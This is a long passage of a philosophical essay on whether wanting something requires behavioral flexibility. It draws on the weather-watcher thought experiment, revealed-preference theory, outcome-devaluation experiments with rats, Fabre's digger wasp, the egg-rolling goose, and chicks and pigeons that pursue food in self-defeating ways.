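Nobody can list everything that might mask a want, so defenders of the criterion need some general limit on the circumstances they appeal to. Milligan accepts a limit proposed by Strawson, that the change that triggers a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. For example, someone may be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a heap of the same chemicals that make up their body is not, even though it would applaud if it first became a person just like them.

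Imagined changes to an existing agent can also go too far. Milligan's example is Gandhi, who would have tried to commit serial murder if he had come to believe that it was desirable and that the time was right, but it would be absurd to infer that he was disposed to commit murder. This imagined Gandhi would be the same human being, but his values would be so different that his behavior would reveal nothing about the real one. For the same reason, imagining that a contented prisoner has come to value freedom can't show that he wants to leave.

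Milligan also excludes changes in beliefs about which acts would bring an outcome about. On his view, someone who would act only after coming to believe that the act would work isn't yet disposed to do it, only disposed to acquire that disposition. This is harder to accept, because most of the flexibility that action-based theories attribute to people depends on such changes of belief. When Janet set off for the fridge to look for a mango, for example, she believed there was one in it. On Milligan's view, she was not then disposed to go to the store if the fridge turned out to be empty.

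Milligan acknowledges that some regard the distinction as a quibble, citing Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998). He replies that it matters in ethics, because a person already disposed to do terrible things is corrupt, whereas one who might become so disposed is at worst morally weak. This is a good reason to insist on the distinction when someone's values change, but a much weaker one when only their belief about where the mangoes are changes.

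The prisoner may satisfy even Milligan's stricter limit, because Milligan lets agents notice what situation they are in, as an operagoer must notice that the opera is over before applauding. The prisoner already believes that open doors are ways out of rooms, so if another door opened, he would only have to see it. A reasonable rule would let the agent's surroundings, the working of its limbs and its available information vary, but hold fixed what it cares about and how well it can think. The prisoner and the blinking patient are flexible by this rule, but the person turning the wrong key is not if even seeing the right key on its hook would make no difference.

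### The weather watchers

Strawson's weather watchers are rooted to the surface of their planet and "profoundly interested in the local weather". They have sensations, emotions and beliefs but are incapable of any behavior. They can't perform mental actions either, so an image of snow may come to them, but they can't decide to picture it. They know they can't change the weather, but Strawson thinks they can still want it to be sunny. If he is right, they have desires without behavioral flexibility, and their inflexibility isn't due to a damaged ability that could be repaired.

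In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that even weather watchers can have inclinations to act. They distinguish inclination from capacity and hold that someone can be inclined to do something they could not possibly do. Their example is Wendy, a weather watcher who strongly favors a snow shower and is averse to rain. If Wendy could picture things at will and thought picturing snow would help bring it about, she would picture snow. But it is not true that she would picture rain if she thought that would bring rain.

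This reply faces a technical obstacle. On the standard account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the nearest possible situations where A holds. If Wendy could not possibly act, there are no situations in which she acts, so the statements about snow and rain are both trivially true. Döring and Eker reject this result because the two statements seem to differ in a way that reflects Wendy's psychology.

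They do differ, but the statement about snow is true only because Wendy is in favor of snow, so her counterfactual flexibility can't explain what her wanting snow consists in. It can't be evidence that she wants snow either, because the only way to find out what she would do is to work it out from what she wants. Tugby describes a similar view of goals, on which being directed at a goal is a real property of a system and makes statements about what the system would do true. A defender of the criterion could adopt this view and say that every desire brings some flexibility with it, but would have to give up the idea that desire consists in flexibility.

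Döring and Eker nevertheless deny that Wendy desires snow. They say she merely wishes for it, because nobody can desire an outcome while being sure that nothing they could do, in any possible situation, would contribute to it. Their verdict depends more on her belief that no action could affect the weather than on her immobility. Their condition would not rule out her desiring that a boulder be out of her line of sight, if she knew that a push would move it. Nor would it rule out a desire for snow in a weather watcher that had never thought about action and so had never concluded that action was useless.

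Döring and Eker support the distinction between wishing and desiring with evidence from English. People can say "I wish that I had been there" but not "I want that I had been there". This is some reason to think that one can't want the past to be different, but no reason to think that one can't want it to snow. "I want it to snow tomorrow" is ordinary English, and few people who say it expect to have any influence. Milligan adds the case of bereaved people, who want someone back and know that nothing can be done. Döring and Eker accept that "I want him back!" sounds natural, but they take it to report a wish. They are entitled to reserve "desire" for attitudes to things one might influence, but then it is unsurprising that desire, so defined, is connected with action.

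Real people may pose a harder problem than Wendy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Strawson's argument might apply to people whose neurological injuries have removed their dispositions to act. Unlike the patient on the operating table, who can't move but is still inclined to stop the surgeon, these people would have lost the inclination too. Imagining the injury healed doesn't solve the problem, because healing it would restore the missing disposition. Strawson would say that they still want things if they are disposed to be pleased or displeased by how things turn out.

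It isn't clear, however, why wanting should require feeling if it doesn't require a disposition to act. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting is not a disposition to act, and imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure as well. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, and their attitude could be expressed as "Let it be the case that it snows". Roughley takes this attitude to be the core of wanting, but admits that people might not call it "wanting" in the everyday sense.

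Readers who find it obvious that Strawson's original weather watchers want sunshine may be relying on their own experience of wanting it, which comes with a readiness to adapt, for example by moving a picnic indoors. Even so, Strawson's description is not obviously incoherent, and it casts doubt on the idea that flexibility is part of the concept of wanting. His case is much less relevant to animals and people who can act but fail to vary what they do.

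### A choice from a set of one

An agent without alternatives gives no evidence of what it wants, but it may still want something. Economists can separate a lack of evidence from a lack of desire using the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. In this theory, an observer infers what people prefer from what they choose, so the observer needs to know both which option a person took and which others were available.

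Suppose a canteen offers one or more of soup, salad and pasta, and a customer has to take one dish. Ignoring ties, she could rank the three dishes in six ways. If she takes soup when salad is also available, her choice rules out the three rankings that put salad above soup. If only soup is available, she will take it whatever her ranking, so her choice rules out none. In the theory's notation, where C(S) is what a person chooses from a set S, C({soup}) = {soup} for everyone.

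If soup is the only option, a person's choosing it is no evidence that she likes soup or that she doesn't. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He can't leave, and he is delighted to stay. His staying doesn't show that he wants to stay, because he would have stayed even if he didn't.

A customer whose canteen serves only soup may still prefer salad. If the canteen added salad to the menu and she immediately took it, it would be more plausible that the larger menu had revealed her preference than that it had created it. This is a problem for the view that a preference is only a pattern of actual choices, since that view implies that someone who has only ever faced single-item menus has no preferences. People who identify preferences with choices can agree that she already preferred salad if they include the choices she would make from menus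 she has never seen. They would then be relying on counterfactual flexibility, which brings difficulties about finks and masks.

A prisoner with one exit still has two options, because he can leave or stay in his cell. If he leaves, he reveals that he prefers leaving to staying, but not whether he wants freedom, a meal or a rest from his cellmate. The patient paralyzed by the muscle relaxant has only one option, since she will lie still whatever she wants. An animal with one way of getting food is more like the prisoner, because it can use that method or refrain, and an experimenter can change what the animal stands to gain by using it.

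## Testing for a want when only one response is available

A rat in a chamber with a single lever can press it or leave it alone. If pressing brings food, the rat may press because it wants the food. Or past rewards may have made the sight of the lever set off pressing, much as a dark shape sets off the snapper's tongue. Watching the rat press can't show which explanation is right, because it would press in either case. The explanations differ on what the rat will do once it no longer wants the food.

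### Outcome devaluation

Early learning theorists such as Thorndike and Hull held that rewards merely strengthen a learned link between a stimulus and a response, as *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* recounts. On this view, a rat need not expect food when it presses a lever. Tolman and others replied that animals expect their actions to have certain results, and act to obtain or avoid them.

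Experimenters use outcome devaluation to test between these views. They first train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, while the rat has no access to the lever, they make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride to make it ill. Finally, they return the lever and count the rat's presses without delivering any food.

Withholding the food in the last stage is essential. If pressing still produced the food, each press would have an unpleasant result, which could weaken even a habit of pressing at the sight of the lever without expecting food. When no food comes, a rat that presses less from the start must be combining two things it learned separately: that pressing used to produce this food, and that this food is now nasty.

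Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. The rats received the two foods on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and a control group an aversion to the other food. In both experiments, the first group pressed less than the control group in a test with no food.

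The control rats had also become ill after eating a familiar food, so a general effect of illness, such as weakness or nervousness, can't explain why the other group pressed less. Adams and Dickinson then let the rats earn food again and found that the two aversions were about equally strong. The difference in pressing therefore depended on which food the lever had produced.

A single response can reveal a preference, because experimenters can change only the food and see how much the rat's pressing depends on it.

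The result is also hard to explain by the kind of switch Bennett warns about, in which something like blood sugar turns a simple link between stimulus and response on and off. Such a switch might explain why a rat stops pressing when it is full, but these rats were equally hungry and pressed at different rates depending on which of two foods had preceded their illness.

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on what the agent expects it to produce and on how much the agent now values that result. They call a learned response a habit if a situation triggers it regardless of its result's current value. A rat that presses a lever just as much after the result has been devalued is pressing out of habit in this sense.

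### The belief criterion and the desire criterion

A desire for food would lead a rat to press a lever only if the rat also believed that pressing was a way of getting food. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defended a standard they had proposed in 1990, under which an animal's action warrants an explanation in terms of belief and desire only if experiments show that it results from a rational interaction between the two. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on a belief that it causes access to an outcome, and the desire criterion requires it to depend on a desire for that outcome.

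Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion by changing how good the food is without changing what the lever does. Experimenters test the belief criterion by doing the reverse. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a common method, in which an animal that has learned to press for food starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. The animal then presses less. An omission schedule goes further by withholding the food when the animal presses.

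An action can meet one criterion without the other. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given the drug MK-801 still responded to changes in the value of their reward, but seemed to have trouble adjusting when the relation between response and reward changed. The paper suggests that their remaining behavior may have been Pavlovian, meaning that a signal for food triggered it regardless of what it achieved. This avoids the odd conclusion that the rats wanted the reward but had no idea how to get it, even though they were still responding for it. Rats also poke their noses less into the place where food arrives when the food loses its value. A drop in responding after devaluation is therefore weak evidence of a want unless something shows that the animal was responding in order to get the food.

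People say that a dog wants its dinner without running such tests, so these criteria may seem severe. Heyes and Dickinson defend them by arguing that evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings, so behavior that involves no beliefs or desires will also look rational in the situations for which it evolved. Only unusual situations, in which the normal response no longer makes sense, can distinguish such behavior from behavior guided by beliefs and desires. Heyes and Dickinson add that unless we can say when explanations by belief and desire are unacceptable, people could use them to explain why sunflowers turn toward the light.

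Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute the claim that an animal has a certain belief or desire, because one can always revise some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agreed that their criteria weren't logically decisive, but said they were useful in practice. If an animal's behavior doesn't change when it should, either the behavior doesn't depend on beliefs and desires or the experimenter has failed to change the relevant one. Heyes and Dickinson gave an example of the second case.

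### Rats that have to find out what a reward is worth

Suppose a researcher trains hungry rats to press a lever, some for a sugar solution and others for dry food, and then makes them all thirsty instead of hungry. If pressing depends on desire, the rats trained with the sugar solution should press more, because a drink ought to be worth a lot to a thirsty rat. The researcher finds no difference between the groups and concludes that pressing does not depend on desire.

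Experiments by Dickinson and Dawson in the late 1980s show that this conclusion would be a false negative. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes the design. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one reward, either sugar solution or food pellets, and to pull a chain for the other. Dickinson and Dawson then made the rats thirsty and tested them without rewards. Rats whose lever had produced sugar solution pressed it more than rats whose lever had produced pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty.

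Dickinson and Dawson called the missing step incentive learning. A rat has to consume a reward in a particular state, such as thirst, to learn how good the reward is in that state. Until then, its pressing reflects the value it gave the reward earlier.

Lopez and colleagues found the same thing with a single lever and a change from high to low thirst. Before lever training, their 32 rats drank a flavored sweet solution, half while thirsty and half after free access to water. All then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Half of each group then had free access to water before a 30-minute test without rewards. The table gives presses in that test as a percentage of presses in the last training session.

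| First drank the solution | Tested thirsty | Tested after free access to water |
|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| After free access to water | 66% | 40% |

Free access to water reduced pressing only in rats that had already tried the solution when they had such access. The rats at 107 percent pressed as if they were still thirsty, even though the solution had become less valuable to them too. When pressing produced the solution again, rats with free access to water pressed at 71 and 77 percent of their training level, compared with 85 and 96 percent for the thirsty groups.

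Lopez and colleagues trained 36 more rats to earn one solution with a lever and another with a chain, to test whether the chamber, rather than the lever, had come to remind the earlier rats of a more or less attractive drink. Each rat had first drunk one of the solutions while thirsty and the other after free access to water. The chamber was equally associated with both solutions. When tested after free access to water, the rats specifically reduced the action that had earned the solution they had already tried in that state, so they must have learned which action produced which drink.

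The same complication can affect tests that use illness. Someone who was sick after eating oysters might go to an oyster bar a week later and discover only when the plate arrives that they can't face them. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that earlier work by Balleine and Dickinson found something similar in rats. A single illness after drinking sugar solution reduced lever pressing only if the rats tasted the solution again before the test. Rescorla, however, found that a single illness reduced lever pressing and chain pulling without any further tasting.

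Balleine and colleagues attribute the conflict to how close the action is to the reward. In their own earlier experiments a rat pressed the lever and then pushed a panel to reach the drink, whereas Rescorla's apparatus had no panel. To test the explanation, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse, to get sugar solution. Some were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately after the session, and the rest six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the solution. In a test without rewards the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the later action less often than the other rats did, but the earlier action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the solution again after the illness reduced the earlier action and had no further effect on the later one.

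A researcher who measured only the earlier action would conclude that the rats still wanted the solution, but one who measured only the later action would conclude the opposite. Asking which researcher is right may be misleading. Balleine and colleagues think that signals for the reward directly influence actions close to it, while the value the animal has learned from experience controls actions further away. An animal's wants may therefore be less unified than ordinary talk of wanting suggests, even when it pursues one thing by a fixed sequence of actions.

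### Whether hunger is a desire

If a hungry or thirsty rat can keep pressing at a rate that does not depend on its hunger or thirst, these states may not be desires at all. Butlin (2017) argues in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* that hunger is not one. He distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, partly because experiments on incentive learning show that they influence action differently. A desire for pellets can lead a rat to press for them. Hunger acts less directly, by changing how rewarding the pellets are when the rat eats them, which then changes what the rat desires.

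Matthen (2023), in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, defends the more familiar view that hunger is a desire to eat. Hunger gives a person a reason to eat without any further desire, but that reason competes with others, so a hungry examiner due at a PhD examination can put off lunch. Hunger also guides learning as desires do. Someone who finds delicious food on an obscure street while hungry in a strange city is more likely to go down that street the next time they are hungry there.

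In his brief direct reply to Butlin, Matthen thinks they disagree about what it is for one desire to derive from another. For Matthen, a person reaches a derived desire by reasoning from a more general one, and nobody reasons their way into being hungry. He takes Butlin to treat derivation as applying some condition to a more general disposition, however that comes about.

We can accept the experimental results and still call hunger a desire. Matthen's central example in animals is a hungry dog eating from its bowl, whereas the experiments that challenge his view concern actions at some distance from food. Balleine and colleagues report that, without incentive learning, changes in hunger and thirst altered how often rats pushed the panel in front of the food but not how often they pressed the lever. Hunger could therefore be a desire to eat that immediately controls approaching and eating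 food, but controls learned ways of getting food only after further experience.

Whether that is enough for desire depends on how much flexibility desire requires. On the belief version of the action-based theory, a hungry rat seems to lack a desire to eat if it has learned that the lever produces food but presses it no more than a full rat does. A defender of Matthen could answer that the rat lacks a belief rather than a desire, because it hasn't yet learned that this particular food is good to eat when hungry. That answer is plausible when the reward is an unfamiliar sugar solution that the rat has never drunk while thirsty. But it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any failure to act could be explained by a missing belief.

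### What long training with one lever does

Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 lever presses pressed less for the food once it was devalued, but rats trained with 500 did not. The longer training had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. Both groups had a single lever, so having only one response available does not by itself make an animal insensitive to the value of its reward.

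Kosaki and Dickinson (2010), in *Choice and contingency in the development of behavioral autonomy during instrumental conditioning*, tested whether having a second response would prevent the change. They trained all their rats extensively. Some had two levers available, each producing a different food. Others had one lever that produced one of the foods, and received the other food without having to do anything. Each lever produced food only for the first press after an unpredictable interval averaging 60 seconds. When one of the foods was later devalued, the rats trained with two levers pressed less for it, but the rats trained with one lever did not.

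The single-lever rats had also eaten two kinds of food, so variety in what they ate was not enough to keep them sensitive. Sensitivity may depend on how closely a rat's rate of pressing correlates with its rate of reward, which Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) describe as the correlation view in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*. A rat with one lever settles into pressing at a steady rate, so it has little chance to notice that it gets less food when it presses less. A rat with two levers keeps switching between them, and each time it leaves a lever it stops earning that lever's food, which gives it repeated evidence of what each lever earns.

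Hu and colleagues tested whether a rat has to make the choice itself. Their rats also had two levers that produced different rewards, food pellets and a vanilla-flavored sugar solution, but only one lever was in the chamber at a time. The levers alternated every five minutes, with a minute's break in between. Rewards eventually became available about every 90 seconds for a group on a "lean" schedule and about every 15 seconds for a group on a "rich" schedule. After 15 sessions, the researchers devalued one reward by pairing it with illness. The lean group then pressed less for that reward, but the rich group did not.

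An animal can thus remain sensitive to the value of a reward after long training even if it never has two levers in front of it at once. However, all these rats used both levers in each session, and the experiment had no group trained with only one lever. It therefore doesn't show whether the lean group stayed sensitive because its levers alternated or because its rewards came slowly.

The rich group had also received many more rewards. Hu and colleagues reversed this in another experiment by ending each period after a set number of rewards. For most of training, rats on the rich schedule received about 12 rewards per lever in each session, and rats on the lean schedule about 50. Both groups pressed less for the devalued reward. In a further experiment, each rat had one rich lever and one lean lever that produced the same food, with fewer rewards from the rich lever. Devaluation had a stronger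 effect on the rich lever. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards may speed up the growth of both goal-directed control and habit, so which one controls behavior depends on how far training has gone.

Having two responses available does not guarantee sensitivity to devaluation either. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2024) trained rats with two levers and signals that indicated which one would deliver a reward. As Hu and colleagues describe the result, the rats' choice between the levers could be insensitive to devaluation. They pressed the lever that matched the signal even when its reward had been devalued. So a rat can regularly use both responses without its choice between them depending on what it wants. In another of Turner and Balleine's experiments, the rats followed the signals and were also sensitive to devaluation, so signals don't always produce habits.

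### Sensitivity to value and variety of means

These experiments measure a different kind of flexibility from the one James had in mind. His test is whether Romeo, who still wants to reach Juliet, has another way to get to her when a wall blocks him. Devaluation leaves the response available and tests whether the animal still makes it after the reward has lost its attraction. The equivalent test for Romeo would be whether he still climbs the wall after falling out of love.

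An animal could have either kind of flexibility without the other. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's chamber could get their food only by pressing, and they pressed less when the food became unattractive. Bennett's "behaviorally frozen" animals have countless ways of getting food but could not give up a way that became unpleasant.

In ordinary animals, flexibility and sensitivity to value often go together. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* provides an example. Suppose a rat always starts in the south arm of a cross-shaped maze and turns left to find food in the west arm. If it starts in the north arm instead, it can turn right to reach the place where it found food, or it can repeat its left turn and end up in the east arm. Untreated rats slightly favored the place, though not significantly. Among rats that had already filled up on the food they expected, significantly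 more repeated the turn. The rats seem to have used their ability to reach the food from a new starting point, which is a form of plasticity, mainly when they wanted the food. The repeated turn was both rigid and insensitive to value.

This makes sense if both kinds of flexibility depend on the animal having some idea of the outcome. An animal that knows it is going to the food can take a new route there or decide not to go. But a creature could know what its one action achieves, and whether that is worth having, without knowing another way to get it.

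Whether an action expresses a desire more plausibly depends on its sensitivity to the outcome's value than on how many means the agent uses. The number of means depends largely on the agent's beliefs and abilities. If Janet forgot that her friend could bring her a mango, she would have one fewer way of getting a mango, but she would want one just as much. Changing the outcome's value changes the want itself, so if the action stays the same, it is hard to see how the want was producing it. Sensitivity to value is not enough, as the rats given MK-801 suggest. The animal must also be sensitive to whether its action works. But a creature with one response can meet that condition too, by responding less when food arrives regardless of what it does.

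So a creature with only one means could in principle satisfy both the belief criterion and the desire criterion. It would be a counterexample to the flexibility criterion if that criterion requires several means, but it would meet the criterion if behavior only has to vary with what the action will achieve and what the result is worth. Experiments with real rats don't settle which version is right, because a rat with one lever still has its legs, teeth and paws, and Lopez and colleagues' rats also readily learned to pull a chain. A rat in a bare chamber, like the prisoner, lacks opportunities, but it has plenty of counterfactual flexibility.

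Desire may not require any particular action to be sensitive to value. The rats that Kosaki and Dickinson trained with one lever pressed it in a way that no longer depended on what the food was worth to them, but this doesn't mean that they had stopped wanting food or caring which kind they got. A rat with an aversion to a food will refuse it even just after pressing the lever that used to produce it, so the rat presses without wanting the food. Before the aversion, a hungry rat with the same training would have eaten the food eagerly. This is good evidence that it wanted the food, although its pressing may already have stopped depending on that want.

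Long training with one option seems to stop a want from controlling an action without removing the want. The loss of control may also be limited to that action. A rat whose pressing no longer depends on whether it wants the food may still care what it eats, and may still be able to learn another way of getting food it likes.

This suggests a way to test Peacocke's fly-catcher, if such an animal existed. An experimenter could make flies taste revolting and see whether the animal kept its tongue in when the next fly came near. If it did, that would show that it had been catching flies because it wanted them, even though it had only one way of catching them. If it kept catching flies and spitting them out, the catching would be a habit or reflex, but the spitting would be some evidence that the animal had cared all along about what it ate.

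## Fixed routines in wasps, geese, chicks and pigeons

Peacocke's fly-catcher is imaginary, but researchers have studied real animals that repeat a fixed routine even when it doesn't work. A digger wasp goes back into its burrow every time someone moves its prey. A greylag goose finishes its egg-rolling movement even after the egg is gone. Hungry chicks chase a food cup even though chasing it makes it move away, and pigeons peck at a light even though they lose food with each peck. All four seem to show rigidity of means.

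Whether these routines threaten the flexibility criterion depends on what causes them. Perhaps the animal wants nothing, and a stimulus sets off the movement. Perhaps it wants the outcome, but the want doesn't control the movement. For example, a patient who wants an eye test to be over may still blink at every puff of air, though each blink means another puff. Or perhaps the animal wants the outcome but has a mistaken belief, possibly one it can't give up, about how to get it.

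An animal that wants nothing is not a counterexample. If it has a want that doesn't control the movement, we need to know how it behaves when the want does control what it does. An animal that has a want, and a belief it can't change about how to get what it wants, would resemble the person who keeps turning the wrong key. It would be a counterexample if it had no other way of pursuing what it wants.

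### The wasp and the moved cricket

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks its burrow with paralyzed crickets for its young to eat. It leaves each cricket at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and drags the cricket in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that if he moved the cricket a few inches while the wasp was inside, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and went in again without it. He did this forty times to one wasp, which never took the cricket straight in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story in 1963 without naming Fabre, and Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous among philosophers and cognitive scientists. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behavior that looks intelligent.

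In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the original observations and found that they don't support the usual moral. Fabre described another colony of the same species in which the wasps dragged the cricket straight in, some after only two or three trials. Wooldridge's apparent source, a popular biology book from 1931, gave Fabre's result and then immediately described an American wasp that broke the routine, but Wooldridge left out the second case. The simple version is still taught, for example in NC State University's *Case Study* on sand wasps, which presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behavior.

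George and Elizabeth Peckham, Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann all repeated the test, with these results:

| Tester | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | *Sphex*, one colony | Same routine every time, 40 times for one wasp |
| Fabre | Same species, another colony | Wasps took the cricket straight in, some after 2 or 3 trials |
| The Peckhams | One American *Sphex*, on three days | Took the prey straight in after at most 7 repeats |
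| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then straight in |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repeats |
| Brockmann | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the routine all 15 times, 10 broke it |

Brockmann's 1985 study is the most systematic. She moved each wasp's prey to 15 places in random order, between 2 and 8 centimeters from the entrance. Of the nine wasps that neither finished nor broke the routine, five gave up looking for the prey and four stopped for other reasons. So wasps of one species respond quite differently to the same test, and "the wasp can't do otherwise" is false of many of them, though it may still be true of some of the twelve.

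Even the most obstinate wasp differs from the person with the wrong key, because its method would succeed if the experimenter stopped interfering. It finds the cricket wherever the experimenter has put it and brings it back, which is persistence of a sort. The visit to the burrow may also be useful. Teschner saw that some wasps use it to turn round, so that they come out facing their prey, and these wasps can skip the visit only by learning to turn above ground. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time helps to prevent it from getting stuck in the nest.

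If the wasp wants nothing, each step just triggers the next. Wasps that break the routine don't refute this explanation, because a trigger might weaken with repetition. A better test is whether a wasp can replace the routine with something new. Teschner watched a wasp on a steep slope lose its caterpillar six times because it couldn't grab the caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. On the seventh attempt, the wasp took the caterpillar by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with its legs while turning. A weakened trigger could explain why a wasp drops a step but not why it adopts a new grip, though this evidence comes from only one wasp.

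There is better evidence that the contents of the nest control some of a wasp's behavior. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and visits each without prey before bringing more caterpillars. Baerends and his wife changed the number of caterpillars inside plaster nests and found that the wasp adjusted its later deliveries, sometimes even the next day. Yet the same species may repeat the entrance routine twenty times. If these wasps want anything, they seem to want a well-stocked nest, and that want controls how many caterpillars they bring more closely than how they get them into the nest.

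A wasp might also repeat the visit because it takes the disappearance of its prey as a sign of trouble, such as a parasite nearby. Its belief would be false, since an entomologist moved the prey, but checking again would be sensible. An experimenter could test this by varying what the wasp finds inside. A wasp that goes in to check should behave differently after finding an intruder, whereas one that goes in only to turn round should not need the visit once it has learned to turn outside.

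Keijzer also suggests why people find the story so convincing. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson, moving shapes that normally look alive stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves. Fabre's wasp similarly seems to be under the experimenter's control. If Keijzer is right, this weakens Bennett's appeal to the reaction "Oh, so that's all it was!", because the reaction may come partly from seeing someone control the animal, and not only from learning that its behavior has a simple cause.

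### The goose and the missing egg

While Fabre interrupted his wasps between the steps of a routine, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the modern study of animal behavior, interrupted a goose in the middle of a single movement. In a 1938 paper, they described how a nesting greylag goose retrieves an egg from outside the nest. The goose stretches out its neck, puts its bill over the far side of the egg and draws it back toward its breast. The egg wobbles as it rolls, and the goose keeps it on course with small sideways movements of the bill.

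When Lorenz and Tinbergen took the egg away after the goose had begun to pull, the goose kept drawing its bill back to the nest, but the sideways movements stopped. These movements were also missing when the goose rolled a cylinder, which doesn't wobble. Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that the behavior combines a fixed pull, which runs to its end once it has started, with a steering movement that depends on continuous contact with the egg.

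The goose may still have wanted the egg back. Its want might have started the pull without guiding it to the end. Similarly, a man who has started to throw a ball for his dog may complete the throw even if he sees, too late, that the dog has wandered off. His want controlled whether he began the throw but could not stop it halfway.

The goose might instead believe that it still has the egg. The loss of the sideways movements is some evidence against this, because it shows that the egg's absence affects the goose's behavior immediately. But a simple feedback loop between bill and neck could stop those movements without changing what the goose believes.

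The goose's next action would be more informative. If the sight of an egg merely triggers the pull, a goose whose egg has vanished should do nothing about it. Searching for the missing egg would suggest that the goose wanted it, as would switching to a foot or a wing when the bill failed to move an egg.

How a goose feeds is much less relevant to whether it wants its egg. A goose may be very flexible in finding food, but this shows only that it can want things. The chicks' and pigeons' other ways of getting food are more relevant because they concern the same outcome as the rigid behavior.

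### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 young chicks in a straight alley with a food cup that moved when they did. For half of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If such a chick stood 20 centimeters from the cup and walked 5 centimeters toward it, the cup moved 10 centimeters away, leaving a gap of 25. To eat, the chick had to walk 20 centimeters away from the cup from its starting point, while the cup followed it for 40 and caught up. For the other chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking toward it, though further than usual.

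In each half, ten chicks saw only the cup move, and the other ten saw everything in view move with it. The chicks had gone without food overnight and had already learned to eat from the cup. Each had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup in each trial. Chicks began close to the cup and started farther away after each run of four successes. On the last day, they had ten more trials in which the cup and surroundings stayed still.

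| What moved | Distance moved | Successful trials | Successful trials when nothing moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and surroundings | Twice the chick's | 22% | 97% |
| Cup and surroundings | Half the chick's | 94% | 96% |
| Cup only | Twice the chick's | 35% | 100% |
| Cup only | Half the chick's | 99% | 100% |

The chicks could therefore cope with a moving cup, but they failed when their approach drove it away. They were still failing after a hundred trials, although they reached a stationary cup almost every time.

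These chicks very likely wanted something, since some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. Outcome devaluation would show whether they were running in order to eat, but Hershberger tested only hungry chicks.

Hershberger's own explanation is that a chick intends to see the cup get nearer, and its legs move automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. In an ordinary alley this brings it to the food, but when the cup moves twice as far as the chick does, every correction makes the error larger. On this account, the chick can choose what to approach but not which way to walk to get there. It behaves much as if it had an unchangeable belief that walking toward things brings them closer, though it need not have any such belief.

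One chick solved the problem in a different way. Everything it could see moved twice as far as it did, yet it succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its head up, apparently ignoring the cup, and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape that hung above the cup was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup away as the others did, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. The chick had learned to get food without approaching the cup, rather than learning to approach it correctly.

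The chicks that saw only the cup move were also more flexible than you would guess from their 35 percent. In their case, the glitter tape stayed still and marked the spot where chick and cup would meet. At some point, nine of the ten chicks succeeded four times in a row from the farthest starting point by walking to the tape and then turning to eat. They later got worse because they began turning toward the cup too early, which drove it away. Hershberger thinks they were torn between two goals, the tape and the cup. These chicks could walk away from food to get it, but the sight of the cup pulled them off course. Their behavior fits better with a want that only partly controlled the chase than with a fixed belief that only approach works.

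A detour test would help to separate the explanations. If a chick that chases the moving cup will walk away from a stationary one to get round a barrier, it doesn't have a general belief that the way to food is straight ahead. The chicks were also under two weeks old and had spent most of their lives in small, dark cages. Older chicks with more experience might do better, in which case the experiment would show what young chicks have yet to learn rather than what chicks can't do.

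### Pigeons that peck away their food

Pigeons will peck at a light that regularly comes on before food, even though they don't need to peck it to get the food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment by Brown and Jenkins in which 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the light within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. In *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, Williams and Williams (1969) added an omission schedule, in which pecking the light turned it off and prevented the food from coming. A pigeon could get all the food by not pecking the light.

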